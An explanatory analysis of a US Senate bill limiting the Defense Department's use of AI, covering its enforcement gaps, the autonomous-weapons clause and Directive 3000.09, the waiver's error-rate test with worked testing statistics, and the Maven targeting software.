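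The bill has no end date, so its limits would last until Congress changed them. That makes more sense for a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons than for a rule tied to a 2023 directive.

The limits would apply only to the Department of Defense, which includes the National Security Agency. They would not cover the CIA, the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security. The FBI could keep using AI to profile people in ways the bill prohibits for the Pentagon, as long as it obeyed general surveillance laws.

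The bill also does not protect suppliers. It would not reverse Anthropic's supply-chain risk designation or stop the Pentagon from putting "any lawful use" in its contracts, though it would narrow which uses count as lawful. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, had proposed protection for suppliers in the House earlier in March. The Hill reported that his amendment to the Defense Production Act would have stopped federal agencies from "retaliating" against technology companies that restrict their products to reduce risks to Americans. It failed on a party-line vote.

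### Who would enforce the limits

Roberto González, an anthropologist at San José State University who wrote a book on the automation of war, thinks the missing penalties are a serious flaw. Discussing this bill and a later one by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand with Responsible Statecraft, he asked what sanctions military personnel would face for violations. If the answer was "a reprimand or a slap on the wrist", he said, "then what's the point?" Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, who viewed both bills more favorably, conceded that a determined Pentagon "will always find a way to get around Congress".

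The bill's lack of penalties is not unusual. Congress often limits what a department may do without making a violation a crime, and relies on other kinds of pressure. If the Pentagon turned the bill's limits into orders or regulations, service members who disobeyed them could still face discipline under military law. But those orders would do little to prevent a violation that the Secretary had approved.

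Congress's strongest tool is its control over money. It can forbid the Pentagon to spend funds on a particular use of AI, and an official who knowingly breaks a spending ban in an appropriations act can be prosecuted under the Antideficiency Act. Such prosecutions are practically unheard of. Slotkin's bill forbids certain uses of AI but does not mention funds, so Congress would have to add a spending ban separately. Congress can also withhold money for something else until the Pentagon complies. The defense policy act for 2026 withheld a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon gave the two Armed Services Committees unedited videos of its strikes on suspected drug boats.

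That example is not very encouraging. At the February 26 hearing, two months after the act became law, Senator Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the Pentagon had still not submitted the videos or the orders for the strikes. He said he and the Republican chairman, Roger Wicker, had "repeatedly directed" it to provide the information the law required.

Reed was using another tool, the confirmation hearing. Senators can question officials in public and delay or reject a nominee whose department is withholding information. Getting answers can be slow. Senator Tim Kaine of Virginia told Ditlevson at the same hearing that he was still waiting for answers to two written questions from December, totaling six lines. Ditlevson said the answers had to go through legal review. The majority party also controls the committee's agenda and subpoenas, so the minority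 can't do much by itself when the majority doesn't want to confront the administration.

The Pentagon's inspector general, an internal watchdog who also reports to Congress, can investigate violations and demand documents but cannot punish anyone. The Secretary may block an inquiry into intelligence or operational plans on national security grounds, and the inspector general must then inform Congress. The president can also remove the inspector general, which limits the office's independence. Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, in January 2025, along with more than a dozen inspectors general at other agencies.

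Day to day, the Pentagon's lawyers would probably do more to enforce the limits than anyone in Congress. Ditlevson told the Senate Armed Services Committee several times that his office sends its recommendations through the department's general counsel to check that they are lawful. A statute would give those lawyers a reason to refuse a program before it began, and the Secretary could not remove that reason by signing a new directive. This is the best answer to González, but it works better for a clear prohibition than for a standard such as "appropriate levels", which the lawyers would have to interpret. The general counsel is also a political appointee who works for the Secretary.

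## The limit on lethal autonomous weapons

The bill limits autonomous weapons in two sentences. The main one, in the U.S. Senate text, bars lethal force by these weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". The other makes all remaining uses of AI in these weapons subject to the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09.

The clause almost certainly doesn't require a person to approve each strike, though most readers would assume so from Slotkin's press release, which called it a ban on killing "without human authorization". A weapon whose operator approves every target is semi-autonomous, so the clause doesn't apply to it. If "appropriate levels of human judgment" meant approval of each strike, no autonomous weapon could meet the standard, and the clause would be a roundabout way of banning them all.

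The phrase about human judgment comes from the directive. According to the Congressional Research Service, it requires broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of it. For example, a commander might learn that the enemy has radars in a stretch of empty desert and release a weapon to hunt them for two hours. The commander has exercised judgment in this sense, even if nobody sees a target before the weapon hits it. The press release is accurate only if "authorization" can mean approving the hunt as a whole rather than each target.

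### The wording

The main prohibition covers only "lethal force", which the bill does not define. Lawyers could argue either way about whether a lethal weapon, such as an explosive drone, uses lethal force when it destroys an unattended radar and kills no one. The distinction may not matter much, because an attack that isn't lethal force falls under "all other uses" and has to follow the directive, which also requires appropriate levels of human judgment and covers non-lethal force.

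The bill doesn't define "autonomous weapon system" either. Officials would probably use the directive's definition, because the clause cites the directive by name, but they would then have to decide whether the directive's exclusions also apply. These include mines, cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms. A modern mine that used AI to tell a tank from a truck would seem to fit the definition, since it picks its own target after someone has switched it on. If the exclusions don't apply, the bill might require human supervision of such a mine, which would be hard to arrange.

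The bill could also have been clearer about "all other uses". The directive's most concrete requirement is that senior officials review an autonomous weapon before the Pentagon develops or fields it. Read literally, the bill makes the directive binding only for uses other than lethal force, so someone could argue that the review of lethal weapons would remain a matter of policy rather than law. The better reading is probably that developing and fielding a weapon are "other uses", distinct from firing it. The bill's waiver provision supports this reading because it allows waivers at both stages.

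### Directive 3000.09

Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the original 2012 directive and later joined the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The introduction to his commentary on the revised text, *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), calls the 2023 version the first major update since 2012. The Pentagon described the changes as more modest. Garamone (2023) wrote in an official news article, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that the core of the directive remained unchanged. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the revision, spoke mainly of "clarifying the language" in Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the revision did not radically change the policy, and considered the revised policy an inadequate response to the ethical,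 legal and security risks of these weapons.

The directive's central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The Department of Defense never defines that phrase, but it attaches practical requirements to it. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator for further input. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status and switch its functions on and off. The Pentagon must also test it in realistic conditions against an opponent trying to defeat it.

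Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, holds the research and engineering post.

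Before development, the officials review the plans and verify, for example, that the weapon's way of picking targets accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, they review test results, which must show how the weapon performs and that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behavior. If a later version differs substantially, for instance in its algorithms or the kinds of target it attacks, the officials must review it again at both stages.

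Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review, though they must still meet the human-judgment standard:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the Pentagon intends them to pick their own targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire at objects and not at people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by firing at objects;
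- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example to stop an engine.

A supervised sentry gun that shot at people would not qualify for any of these exemptions.

The directive also has its own waiver, with no set time limit. In cases of urgent military need, any one of the four officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review. The waiver removes only the review, so the weapon would still have to allow appropriate human judgment.

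Slotkin's bill may write the directive's waiver into law along with the rest of the directive. The bill requires only consistency with the directive, and a deputy secretary who skipped the review by the directive's own procedure would arguably meet that requirement. The bill also contains a stricter waiver that only the Secretary can sign, and it does not explain how the two waivers interact.

### What the bill adds

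The most important new word is "supervision". The directive treats operator-supervised weapons as one type of autonomous weapon and does not require supervision of the others. If the bill required that kind of supervision for all of them, it would rule out lethal weapons that keep fighting after they lose contact with their operators. Those are the weapons a military would most want where an enemy jams its radios.

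But the word "supervision" could change a great deal or almost nothing, because "appropriate levels of" seems to apply to it as well as to "judgment." A Pentagon lawyer could argue that for a weapon out of radio contact, the appropriate level is to supervise the mission, by choosing the area and setting a time limit, and that nobody needs to watch the weapon itself.

The bill also applies the human-judgment standard to how weapons are used, while the directive applies it mainly to how they are designed. Under the bill, firing a well-designed weapon would still be illegal if the people in charge at the time exercised no real judgment. The bill covers fewer types of weapons, though, because the directive's standard also applies to semi-autonomous ones.

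Otherwise the clause mostly repeats existing policy, but putting that policy into a statute has some value. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, described an October report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog agency. Officials acknowledged that the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects don't always closely follow its own AI guidelines. The 2023 directive requires AI in weapons to comply with the department's ethical principles. For example, staff must be able to understand how a system works and switch it off if it misbehaves. Ignoring those principles in an autonomous weapon is currently an internal matter, but under the bill it would arguably be unlawful. Program managers still might not behave differently, since the bill has no penalties.

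### Three weapons

The clause doesn't cover a drone whose operator approves each target, even if the approval is hurried or careless, because such a drone is semi-autonomous. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, came close to the boundary. As Just Security describes it, operators picked the final target groups, but the drones could adjust their flight after losing the radio signal, prioritize targets and detonate by themselves. Because a person had selected the targets, the Pentagon would probably class a similar American drone as semi-autonomous. If the drone also had a mode for picking its own targets, it would need the senior review, but firing it would still satisfy the bill if an operator approved each target.

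The harder case is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. According to Ukrainian intelligence, in February 2025 Russia deployed an autonomous one, the V2U, which can reportedly find, choose and hit targets with no operator involved. An American equivalent would need senior approval twice, and commanders would have to exercise appropriate judgment and supervision whenever they used it. The decision to release it would probably satisfy that requirement over open sea, with a one-hour limit and no civilian ships nearby, but probably not over a town full of vehicles, where the commander could not know what the weapon would encounter.

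Most real missions would fall between those two, and the answer would then depend on how well the sensors work, how long the weapon flies and whether anyone can call it back. The bill gives no guidance on these factors. There is no public report that the United States has deployed an offensive weapon of this kind, according to Just Security, but the Pentagon has not directly denied deploying one.

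Ships have had automatic defense guns for decades. The Phalanx, which many American warships carry, uses radar to find incoming missiles and shoot them down. The crew can set it to fire by itself and can stop it, so it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. It is exempt from the senior review because it protects a crewed ship by firing at objects rather than people. The bill would almost certainly permit it because the captain exercises judgment by turning it on in dangerous waters, the crew supervises it, and shooting down a missile may not count as lethal force. Requiring someone to approve every shot would endanger the sailors, who may have only seconds to react.

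### Weapons without AI, and AI that only recommends

The bill limits only the use of AI, so it may not apply to the Phalanx, which dates from around 1980 and follows rules that engineers wrote in advance. The directive covers autonomous weapons with or without AI, and sets extra conditions for those that use it.

A program manager who wanted to avoid the law would therefore have a reason to call a weapon's software conventional. This might not work, because the statutory definition of AI is broad. Also, a weapon that has to distinguish many kinds of target in a crowded area generally needs modern AI. The gap is probably small, but a crude weapon that attacked anything with a hot engine could fall outside the statute, while a more discriminating weapon would have to comply.

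There is a much bigger gap for software that only recommends targets, such as Palantir's Maven. If people approve the targets and then attack them with aircraft or ordinary guided missiles, the clause does not apply, and the directive probably doesn't cover the software either.

The military uses this software on a large scale. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites a sworn declaration about the Iran war in which the Pentagon's chief AI officer said that a government version of xAI's chatbot Grok contributed to work in Maven that sent over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours, or about one target every three minutes. In early testing, Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In snow, its accuracy fell to 30%. Current versions are probably much better, but people tend to defer to a machine's recommendation,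 especially under time pressure, so their approval can become a formality.

Human control did not prevent the strike on the girls' school in Iran. According to the latest reporting cited by Just Security, commanders bypassed warnings that their intelligence was out of date. Nobody has publicly attributed the strike to an AI error, and the Pentagon has not announced that its investigation is complete.

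The think tank CSIS argues in *Defining Autonomy* that software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. That change would not necessarily bring Maven under the bill, because the system would still be semi-autonomous if a person approved each target. A more direct provision in the House's defense bill would extend the directive to AI that recommends or materially influences decisions about the use of force.

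There is a case for leaving such software out of this clause, because a rule for everything that influences a strike would also cover a tool that helps an analyst sort satellite images. Just Security considers that use low-risk if the analyst checks the results. The difficult cases are tools that nominate targets or recommend strikes. For those, Congress would need rules about how much time and information the approving officer must have. The bill's distinction between weapons that choose targets and weapons that don't does not address either requirement.

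### The dispute over "appropriate"

Roberto González, the anthropologist who criticized the bill's lack of penalties, also objected to its main standard. He told Responsible Statecraft that leaving "appropriate" undefined is a "loophole that's likely to render the proposed legislation meaningless".

The vagueness is deliberate. In 2016 the U.S. Mission to the United Nations explained that the right level of human judgment depends on the weapon's operating environment. A 2018 government paper added that it can differ between functions of the same weapon. A rule strict enough for the loitering munition searching for targets over a town would prevent the ship's gun from defending the ship, while one loose enough for the gun would permit the munition to do far too much. Congress could write a separate rule for each type of weapon, but engineers would soon build a weapon that fit none of them.

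American law often relies on words like "appropriate". The Fourth Amendment forbids "unreasonable" searches, and few people would call it meaningless. But courts have spent more than two centuries working out what is unreasonable, mostly in public. Slotkin's bill gives nobody a right to sue, and the Pentagon keeps most of the relevant facts secret, so judges would rarely, if ever, interpret "appropriate". The Pentagon would decide how much human judgment its own weapons need. This seems to be the strongest argument on González's side.

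Calling the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" meaningless still goes too far, since it rules out using no judgment at all. A commander would break the law on any reading by releasing a weapon with no idea who was in the area, or by giving drones a standing order to kill whatever their software classed as hostile. The directive also gives the phrase some content by requiring testing, training and limits on time and area.

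But the Pentagon doesn't defend such uses now, so the clause would mainly restrain a future Pentagon that did. González is right that the clause decides little in the contested cases. William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, also saw loopholes but credited the sponsors with a text that others could debate and perhaps improve. Mark Kelly and Adam Schiff later described human control more fully in their own bills. A smaller fix would keep the word "appropriate" but require the Pentagon to tell Congress what level of human judgment it considered appropriate for each weapon, and why.

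### The 2023 version and Trump's order to rewrite it

The bill cites the directive by date, so the statute would still require both senior reviews for AI in autonomous weapons even if a new version of the directive dropped one. But it would also preserve the 2023 version's defects and its list of responsible offices. If the Pentagon merged two of those offices, it would be unclear who should sign.

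The date offers less protection than it seems to. The 2023 directive relies on other documents, including the department's responsible AI strategy, and the bill doesn't specify which versions of those apply. The main prohibition on lethal force doesn't mention the directive. If a new directive explained "appropriate levels of human judgment" more loosely, Pentagon lawyers could be tempted to read the statute the same way. If a case ever reached court, the court might prefer the meaning the phrase had when Congress adopted it.

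This became a practical concern on June 5, 2026, when President Trump ordered the 90-day rewrite. The Pentagon's restraints were already in some doubt. The Arms Control Association wrote in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that Hegseth's January order on "any lawful use" implied a reassessment of earlier limits.

The White House memorandum gives only general instructions for the new text, which must account for rapidly evolving AI, respect the chain of command and follow the memorandum's overall policy. That policy calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is close to what Slotkin's bill may mean by supervision. It does not use the phrase "human judgment", and it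 mentions "appropriate human oversight" only in a claim that foreign competitors have little regard for it. It also requires a classified annex, so some rules on national security AI may be secret.

Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for lawful use. According to the introduction to an assessment by Nguyen and Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, this keeps accountability within the military chain of command and gives external regulators no role. Slotkin's bill would not create an external regulator either, but Congress would set the standard that commanders had to meet.

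Senator Ruben Gallego, Democrat of Arizona, worried about the speed of the rewrite. In a June letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. He told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision to kill makes killing easier, and therefore going to war easier. He had received no answer by then. Horowitz was less concerned, because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. That is a good reason to expect careful testing, but it is less reassuring about human judgment, because a weapon can reliably hit the kind of target its programmers chose in a place where no commander should have sent it.

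The 90 days ended on September 3. By early December, the 2023 directive still appeared to be the latest public version. It may no longer be in force, because the Pentagon could have signed an update without releasing it. The Pentagon would have to notify the defense committees, but they would not have to make the notice public. Until an update is published, outsiders cannot know whether it keeps the human-judgment standard, shortens the reviews or extends the rules to targeting software.

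## The waiver for autonomous weapons and its error-rate test

Under subsection (c) of the bill, the Secretary of Defense could waive the limit on an autonomous weapon for up to a year at a time. The Secretary could not waive the ban on using AI to launch nuclear weapons or the limit on surveillance, and both would still apply to a weapon with a waiver.

The Senate text lets the Secretary waive the "prohibitions" on autonomous weapons. Because the word is plural, a waiver would probably remove two statutory requirements: that the weapon use lethal force only with appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision, and that its AI comply with the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. The directive would still apply as Pentagon policy, which the Secretary can change.

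### How the Secretary would issue a waiver

Under the bill, only the Secretary could sign a waiver, "without delegation", whereas the Deputy Secretary can also sign one under the directive. With the bill's stricter rule, senators would at least know whom to question if a weapon killed the wrong people.

Each waiver applies to "a system", which probably means a type of weapon, so one waiver could cover thousands of identical drones. The Secretary could renew a waiver for up to another year, and the bill sets no clear limit on the number of renewals.

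The Secretary would have to certify in writing to the congressional defense committees (the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both chambers) that "extraordinary circumstances" affecting national security require the waiver, and that the weapon errs no more often than trained people doing the same job. The bill doesn't define "extraordinary circumstances." A war against an enemy that jams radio links would probably qualify. A general need to keep up with China probably shouldn't, since a rivalry that lasts for decades is hardly extraordinary, but the text doesn't rule it out.

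The Secretary must then notify Congress within five days after issuing a waiver for a weapon's formal development or for its fielding, which means making it available for operations. A substantial modification to a weapon that already has a waiver also requires a notice. Each notice must give the reasons for the waiver, its expected duration and a description of the weapon, along with these details:

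- assessments of how the weapon performs under realistic conditions, and test results comparing its error rate with that of human operators;
- the training and tactics that go with it;
- when and where the military intends to use it;
- measures to prevent unintended attacks and limit the damage from them;
- procedures for switching its functions on and off, and for monitoring it after deployment.

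Much of this list comes almost word for word from the Department of Defense directive, which requires senior officials to verify most of these points before they let the military field a weapon. The bill instead has the Secretary describe them to Congress afterwards. The list also omits the legal review that the directive requires before fielding.

The notice must be unclassified, but the Secretary may add a classified annex and decides what goes into it. Test results and the planned area of use would probably go in the annex, and reasonably so, because an enemy who knew how a weapon fails could exploit that knowledge. The public might learn little more than that a waiver existed, and perhaps not even that, since the bill does not require anyone to publish the notice.

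### Drafting slips

The bill twice refers to notifications "under paragraph (1)", although paragraph (2) creates them and paragraph (1) deals with the certification. Lawyers would probably understand the intended reference, but some of the bill's other mistakes could matter more.

Paragraph (1) allows a waiver only "if" the Secretary certifies the two findings to the committees, which suggests that the certification comes first. But paragraph (2) lets the Secretary submit the certification with the notice, up to five days after issuing the waiver. If paragraph (2) governs the timing, the Pentagon could use a weapon in combat for up to five days before notifying Congress.

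The list of events that require a notice does not include renewals. The committees would receive a new certification but perhaps no new test results, even if a year of combat had shown that the old results were wrong.

The rule on modifications copies the directive's list of changes that require a new senior review. But a notice is all the bill clearly requires for these changes, and it leaves open whether the Secretary must certify the new version's error rate. Engineers may update an AI weapon's software several times a year, and the original tests would then soon be out of date. The bill requires no notice if an enemy invents a better decoy, because the Pentagon has not modified the weapon.

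The Secretary must certify the weapon's error rate for every waiver, including one that allows formal development to begin. At that stage the weapon may be little more than a design, and nobody can have tested it in realistic conditions. A strict reading of the bill makes such a waiver almost impossible for a new weapon. The Pentagon might use results from a prototype or a simulation, but those would show little about the finished weapon.

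### What the test compares

The probability of the weapon "producing a result inconsistent with commander intent" must not exceed the "documented error rate" of trained people doing an equivalent job under "equivalent conditions". Just Security notes that this requirement goes further than some other Senate proposals, which require rigorous testing without necessarily setting a benchmark for the results.

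The test reflects a common argument for autonomy, that machines make fewer mistakes. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, the Pentagon program behind the Maven targeting software. A member of the Maven team who witnessed a deadly friendly-fire incident in 2011 told Manson that an algorithm "would never have taken that shot". A Google engineer who opposed the project complained that people always say AI will save lives but "don't really specify how". Slotkin's test would require the Pentagon to make a specific claim and have evidence for it.

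The error-rate test is odd for this bill because the one-page summary from the Office of Senator Slotkin calls for keeping some decisions under human control whatever the merits of leaving them to AI. The waiver lets those merits count toward removing human control. It also requires extraordinary circumstances, which reduces the tension because accuracy alone would not justify a waiver.

The bill doesn't assign anyone to document human error, and the Pentagon's records of it are open to dispute. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an October 2019 raid by American special forces on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, Syria. Maven's software detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the arm of a third,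 who said they were farm laborers driving home. The military rejected his claim, then opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results.

If the survivor is right, a person and a machine both contributed to the mistake, and the official record may contain no error. Undercounting human errors would make the bill's test stricter, since the weapon would have to match an unrealistically low rate. The greater danger is that the Pentagon would count human and machine errors differently, or compare the weapon with the worst human record. The fairest method would be to give people and the weapon the same trials, with targets whose identity the testers already know.

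Civilian casualty counts are a poor substitute. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, counted 64 alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017, and 153 in the two years after. The minimum number of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarizes Shabibi's article. Deaths per strike rose from about 0.4 to 0.5. But Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" shortly before Maven arrived, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Kraus also reports that the special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. The figures are therefore weak evidence that AI caused the increase, but they also don't support the claim that it made strikes safer.

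"Equivalent" is equally hard to define. A drone operator often watches a video feed for a long time and can ask a colleague for advice, while a loitering munition may have only seconds to act and no radio link. No human operator does quite the same job under the same conditions. The Pentagon would therefore have to choose a comparison, perhaps the crew of a remotely piloted drone, and that choice could determine whether the weapon passed.

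The human baseline may also already depend on AI. One officer told Manson about approving Maven's suggestions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." If operators work like that, their documented error rate is largely the software's, and a new weapon could pass the test just by matching older software.

### Intended and unlawful

A result can match the commander's intent and still be unlawful. Suppose a commander orders a drone to destroy a rocket launcher beside a crowded market, and it does so as planned, killing 60 civilians. The law of war forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. The commander may therefore have committed a war crime, even though the strike would not count as an error under the bill's definition.

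A waiver would not make such an attack legal, because the law of war would still apply. But the Secretary could certify the weapon without considering whether it can help its users comply with that law. The bill could have used the directive's definition of an "unintended engagement", which refers to the law of war and the rules of engagement as well as the commander's intent.

The result also depends on how broadly one describes the intent. In Barisha, the attack succeeded if the intent was to hit the vehicle, because the helicopters hit it. If the intent was to hit enemy fighters and the men were laborers, the same attack failed. More strikes could count as errors under an order to destroy "military vehicles in this valley" than under an order to destroy anything that moves there, so the less careful order would produce the better score.

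This is a particular problem for a waiver because it allows lethal force with less human judgment than the bill normally requires. When a commander gives less thought to individual targets, there is less intent to compare with the result.

The bill partly corrects this in its requirements for the notice, where the test results must also cover the probability of "misidentifying a target" or "taking unintended action". If a weapon mistook a fuel truck for a missile launcher, and the commander wanted to destroy both, it would have misidentified a target even though the result matched the commander's intent. But the Secretary has to certify only the narrower test. If a weapon passed that test and failed the broader one, the Secretary could issue the waiver and then be unable to write the required notice. A simple fix would be to use the broader test in both places and add compliance with the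 law of war.

### How much testing it would take

Suppose trained operators err 5% of the time. A weapon with the same error rate has a 95% chance of completing one trial without an error, and a 0.95 × 0.95 chance of completing two. Its chance of completing 59 independent trials without an error is just under 5%. So if a weapon does complete 59 trials without an error, testers can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is no higher than 5%. In general, to rule out an error rate of *p* with the same confidence, they need enough error-free trials, *n*, that (1 − *p*)ⁿ is no more than 0.05.

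| Highest acceptable error rate | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

The better the human operators are, the more testing the weapon needs. A few hundred trials might be affordable for a cheap drone, but not for a million-dollar missile. Testers can test a missile's sensors and software repeatedly without firing it, or run simulations, though simulations cover only situations that their designers thought of.

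A weapon that meets the 5% limit can still fail the test. One with a true error rate of 1% would have only about a 55% chance of completing 59 trials without an error. Testing requires many more trials if the weapon is only slightly better than people. To have an 80% chance of showing that a weapon with a true error rate of 4% meets the limit, testers would need about 2,700 trials.

These figures assume that testers know the human error rate exactly. If operators made 5 errors in 100 trials, their true error rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 11%, and the Pentagon would have to decide which rate the weapon must match.

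The bill does not set a confidence level or a minimum number of trials. The Secretary could report an observed error rate of zero after 10 trials without an error, although a weapon that errs a quarter of the time has about a 1 in 18 chance of achieving that result. The notice must contain results that "demonstrate" the comparison, which gives senators a reason to object to such a small test, but the bill doesn't give anyone the power to reject it.

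Independence is probably the hardest condition to meet. Flying a drone 59 times over the same desert, against the same three trucks, is closer to repeating one trial than to running 59 independent ones. The trials would need different weather, terrain, targets and decoys, in roughly the proportions the weapon would face in war. Nobody knows those proportions in advance, and an enemy would try to change them.

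The error rate also depends on what is counted. A drone might examine 10,000 objects, attack 20 of them and get 10 of those attacks wrong. Its error rate is 0.1% per object examined, or 50% per attack. The bill seems to permit either calculation, as long as the human rate uses the same one. The rate per attack matters more to the people on the ground.

### More strikes and shared mistakes

Even a fair test on the bill's terms would compare error rates, not total errors. If people and a weapon both err in 5% of strikes, the weapon passes, even if it makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 strikes while people make 5 in 100.

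Increases on that scale have already happened with people still approving the targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that on the first day of the Iran war the software helped the United States strike ten times as many targets as it could have before. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson put Maven's capacity at about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards.

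More strikes per day don't always mean more strikes in total. If a war plan has a fixed list of 2,000 targets, working through it faster adds no errors by itself and might end the war sooner. But Kraus points out that more efficient targeting could lead commanders to order more strikes, including in places where the strikes put civilians at risk. The bill would require disclosure of when and where the military would use a weapon, but not of the expected number of attacks. With that number, the committees could estimate how many mistakes they were being asked to accept.

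Copies of one weapon can also fail together. If a thousand drones each make one decision with an independent 1% chance of error, they will make about 10 mistakes, and almost never more than 20. But if they all run the same software, a new type of bus or an unusual pattern of shadows could cause them all to err on the same afternoon. The average error rate could still be 1%, with no mistakes on most days and hundreds on a bad one. People can also fail together, as when many crews rely on the same outdated intelligence. But they don't all interpret what they see in the same way, and one of them may notice that something is wrong and call the others.

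### Maven's early results

The best-known public comparison between military AI and human analysts still comes from the early Maven trials, in which the software recognized 60% of tanks, or 30% in snow, while analysts recognized 84%. These figures are now outdated. They seem to come from Manson's early 2024 reporting for Bloomberg on the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which helped develop the system.

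The bill's test would not apply to Maven, which only recommends targets. But an autonomous weapon that performed the same way would clearly have failed the test, with an error rate of 40% against 16% for people. In snow, its error rate would have been 70%. To apply the test in snow, the Pentagon would also need analysts' error rate on snowy images, because people probably do worse in snow too.

Without the number of images, these figures don't show whether the gap of 24 percentage points could be due to chance. That would be very unlikely with 100 images for each side, but possible with 20. The figures also don't distinguish between missing a tank, which in an autonomous weapon would spare an enemy, and labeling a bus as a tank, which could kill the passengers.

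A weapon could also identify a tank correctly but hit the house next to it because the tank's reported location is wrong. According to Ethics Unwrapped, Manson's book reports that Maven's images in Ukraine were off by as much as 50 meters.

Newer figures are hard to find, though the software has almost certainly improved a great deal since those trials. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's image recognition in 2023, credits the system with "high accuracy" in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, but that description can't be compared with a human error rate. MeriTalk reported that the agency has also started a program to accredit such models using common criteria for accuracy and reliability. The program could supply some of the evidence the bill requires, though NGA would be judging a kind of software that it also produces. The Pentagon's operational testing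 office, which sets standards for realistic weapons tests under the directive, might be a better choice.

### A waiver or a vote

Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Responsible Statecraft that the exceptions in this bill and in Senator Gillibrand's are "very strict", because senior officials would have to give a credible explanation. He has a good case on paper, since the Secretary must sign the waiver personally, meet two conditions, report in detail and repeat the process after a year.

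John Ramming Chappell, an adviser at the Center for Civilians in Conflict, accepted that national security bills often include waivers. But he thought it "preferable to require Congress to affirmatively vote" before the military could use weapons that could kill civilians with little or no human intervention. Gillibrand's bill would require such a vote for fully autonomous weapons, and a bill by Senators Coons and Reed would exempt some weapons if Congress did not object.

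Under Slotkin's bill, a weapon with a waiver goes ahead if Congress does nothing, as often happens. To stop it, Congress would normally have to pass a law, which the president could veto. If the bill required a vote instead, the weapon would wait until a majority in both chambers approved it. Chappell described such waivers as limited only by the executive's own findings and reports. That slightly understates the error-rate test, although the same Secretary who wants the weapon would certify that it had passed.

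Waivers are faster, however, because Congress can take months to pass a short resolution. An enemy could also learn what to expect from a public debate. In a crisis, a president might be more likely to ignore a law that has no exception, citing the powers of the commander in chief. These arguments are strongest for a weapon that troops need next week, but weak for formal development, which usually takes years and leaves time for a vote. Congress could require its approval for development and keep a short emergency waiver for fielding, perhaps one that lapsed after 60 days unless both chambers extended it.

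A Secretary might never use the waiver. Requesting one means conceding in writing that a weapon would kill without appropriate levels of human judgment, which officials would be reluctant to do. Because the bill doesn't define "appropriate", the Secretary could much more easily decide that the level of human judgment was appropriate, and would then need no certification, error rate or notice.

The directive's senior review may have had a similar history. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019, seven years after the department created the review, that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. The Pentagon may have had no weapons that needed the review, or it may have designed and classified its weapons to stay outside it. Klare is right that the waiver is strict, but that gives the Pentagon a reason to avoid it. The Senate's defense bill later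 kept the limit but dropped the waiver, including its error-rate test.

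## The ban on using AI to launch nuclear weapons

Subsection (b)(1) of the U.S. Senate text bars the Department of Defense from using AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". This is the shortest of the three limits and the only one without a condition. The Secretary could not waive it, and neither good test results nor close human supervision would create an exception.

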